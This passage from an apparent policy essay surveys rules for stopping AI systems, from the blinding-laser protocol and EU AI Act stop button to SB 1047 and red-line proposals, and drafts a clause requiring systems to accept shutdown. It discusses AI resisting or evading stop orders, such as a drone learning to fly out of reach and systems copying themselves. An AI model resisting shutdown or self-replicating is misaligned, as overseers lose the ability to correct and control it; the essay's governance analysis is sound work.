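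The CCW's 1995 protocol on blinding lasers is the most encouraging precedent for a narrow ban. It forbids using laser weapons "specifically designed" to cause permanent blindness, whether as their only combat function or as one of several, and transferring them to anyone, but it does not forbid developing them. Companies had already built such weapons by 1995. A Chinese manufacturer was offering one for sale that year, and the Pentagon cancelled its own portable laser that autumn.

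The ban has held fairly well. China joined the protocol in 1998, Russia in 1999 and the United States in 2009, and by May 2026 it had 111 parties. No army is known to have adopted blinding as a regular method of war.

More countries have joined the protocol on blinding lasers, but its limits have hardly spread to other technology. The protocol exempts blindness that is an incidental effect of other military lasers, such as range-finders, although armies must take feasible precautions to avoid it. It also doesn't cover dazzlers, which blind people temporarily. American troops in Iraq used dazzlers to warn drivers at checkpoints, and in February 2023 the Philippines accused the Chinese coast guard of temporarily blinding a boat's crew with a laser. China denied harming anyone. The protocol didn't lead to a series of similar bans either, and the CCW has gained only one new protocol since, in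 2003, on explosives left behind after a war.

So a narrow ban can last without expanding, but this one had advantages that a shutdown rule would lack. Armies gave up little under the ban, and the protocol could define the injury medically, with a threshold of 20/200 vision in both eyes on an eye chart. There is no equally simple way to measure how readily an AI system allows itself to be switched off.

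The words "specifically designed" would cause the most difficulty. A ban on AI systems specifically designed to resist shutdown would cover a system that an engineer coded to ignore stop orders, but not the drone that learned to fly behind hills, since nobody designed it to do that. A useful rule would have to cover what a system does, whatever its designers intended. In den Bosch took that approach when he explained that a system's intended purpose does not decide whether it is a LAWS.

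### Stop buttons and red lines outside the military

The EU's AI Act has the best-known civilian stopping rule. Providers of high-risk systems, such as safety components in the electricity supply, must design them so that the people overseeing them can intervene or interrupt them through "a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" that brings the system to a halt in a safe state. The Act also expects overseers to remain aware of automation bias. The stopping rule is stronger than the GGE's measure because it is legally binding and addresses what happens after the stop, which matters as much for a power grid as for a drone in flight.

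The Act does not apply to systems when they are used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI also excludes national defence. If a company sold the same planning model to an electricity supplier and an air force, the Act might require a stop function in the supplier's system but not in the air force's. Yet any tendency to evade shutdown that the model had learned in training could appear in both.

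A 2024 California bill, SB 1047, would have applied earlier in a model's life. Before training began, developers of the largest models would have needed the ability to carry out a "full shutdown". This had to cover training and any versions of the model under the developer's control, but not copies that other people had downloaded. The legislature passed the bill, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, objecting among other things that it singled out models by size and cost.

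Proposals for international "red lines", limits that no AI developer or user may cross, are more ambitious. The Global Call for AI Red Lines, which more than 200 prominent people supported when it launched in September 2025, asked governments to agree on such limits by the end of 2026. One example it suggests is a ban on developing systems that people cannot immediately terminate if they lose meaningful human control. This version of the termination criterion is enough by itself to prohibit a system, whereas in China's definition termination is one of five conditions. It is also stricter, because a system that takes an hour to stop would violate it but would fall outside China's definition, which requires that there be "no way" to stop the system.

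Another set of red lines, from a meeting of Chinese and Western scientists in Beijing in 2024, is closer to the evolution criterion. It includes a rule that no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help. This rule would be easier to apply than a test of human expectations, because an inspector could look for a record of the approval.

| Text | Legal force | What it requires about stopping | What it covers |
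|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 elements | None of their own | People can stop or neutralise the weapon where feasible | Use of LAWS |
| Political Declaration | None | People can disengage or deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways | Deployed military AI |
| EU AI Act | Binding in the EU | People can interrupt the system, which halts in a safe state | High-risk civilian systems |
| Global Call for AI Red Lines | Proposal | No development of systems that people cannot immediately terminate after losing control | AI in general |

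All four texts are about what people are able to do. A system that resisted every stop order would clearly breach the last two, and arguably the others. But none expressly requires a developer to find out whether the system's planning or training would lead it to resist.

### A shared clause on accepting shutdown

Governments could fill that gap with one clause, short enough to use in a weapons protocol, a military declaration or a civilian law. It would apply to any AI system that can act without human approval for each action, and it might require that the system:

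1. carries out a verified stop order that reaches it, ahead of its task and its own protection;
2. does not evade, delay or block such orders, or change who may give them;
3. also stops any copies it has made and any systems it directs;
4. ends in a safe state that people chose in advance.

Developers would have to test for these properties before use and after every material change to the software.

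The clause distinguishes accepting a stop order from being able to receive one. It does not require a radio, so a military could still field a torpedo that nobody can call back. The clause could therefore only supplement existing measures, such as the deactivation measure in the December 2025 draft by the GGE on LAWS.

The clause might have only a modest effect on a typical mission. A recall order stops the drone about 65% of the time, and perfect obedience would raise that only to 72%. But if the drone obeyed only half the time when it rated a target very highly, a recall order would stop it in 36% of those cases, and the clause could double that to 72%.

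Compared with the 2026 elements, the clause would add a duty concerning the weapon's software and the other systems it directs. It would go beyond the Political Declaration by letting people order a stop for any reason, even if the system has not misbehaved. For civilian systems under the AI Act, it would specify that a working stop button is not enough if the software can bypass it. It would also give the red-line proposals a requirement that can be tested before anyone loses control.

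Türkiye would probably object first to the words "and its own protection", because it reads the measure on mission parameters as allowing autonomous self-protection. Requiring orders to be verified partly addresses this concern, since the drone could still reject forged ones. Türkiye's other objection would remain. According to the United Nations transcript, Türkiye said before the GGE adopted its report that the group's work should not become a step towards a binding instrument.

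The United States has called intervention unfeasible for some weapons. The clause avoids most of that problem because it applies only to orders the weapon receives, so the remaining American objection would be to making the clause binding. Russia would be harder to persuade because it wants each state to choose its own forms of control. China asked for deactivation capabilities only "as needed", but it would find the clause hard to oppose in principle because of its own 2022 description of acceptable weapons.

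Some AI safety researchers might also object, because tests cannot yet show that a capable model will accept shutdown outside the test, and a certificate of compliance could give commanders and the public false confidence. That is a good reason to define the duty as looking for resistance and correcting it, and not to treat a passed test as proof. A failed test would still be useful, because it would stop a developer from fielding a system known to resist.

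Delegates could propose the clause at the GGE's March 2027 session without first settling whether the instrument will be binding, though adopting the clause would require consensus. The group's new mandate is to consider measures that help states implement IHL, and Human Rights Watch considers even September's reduced text a sufficient basis for negotiations.
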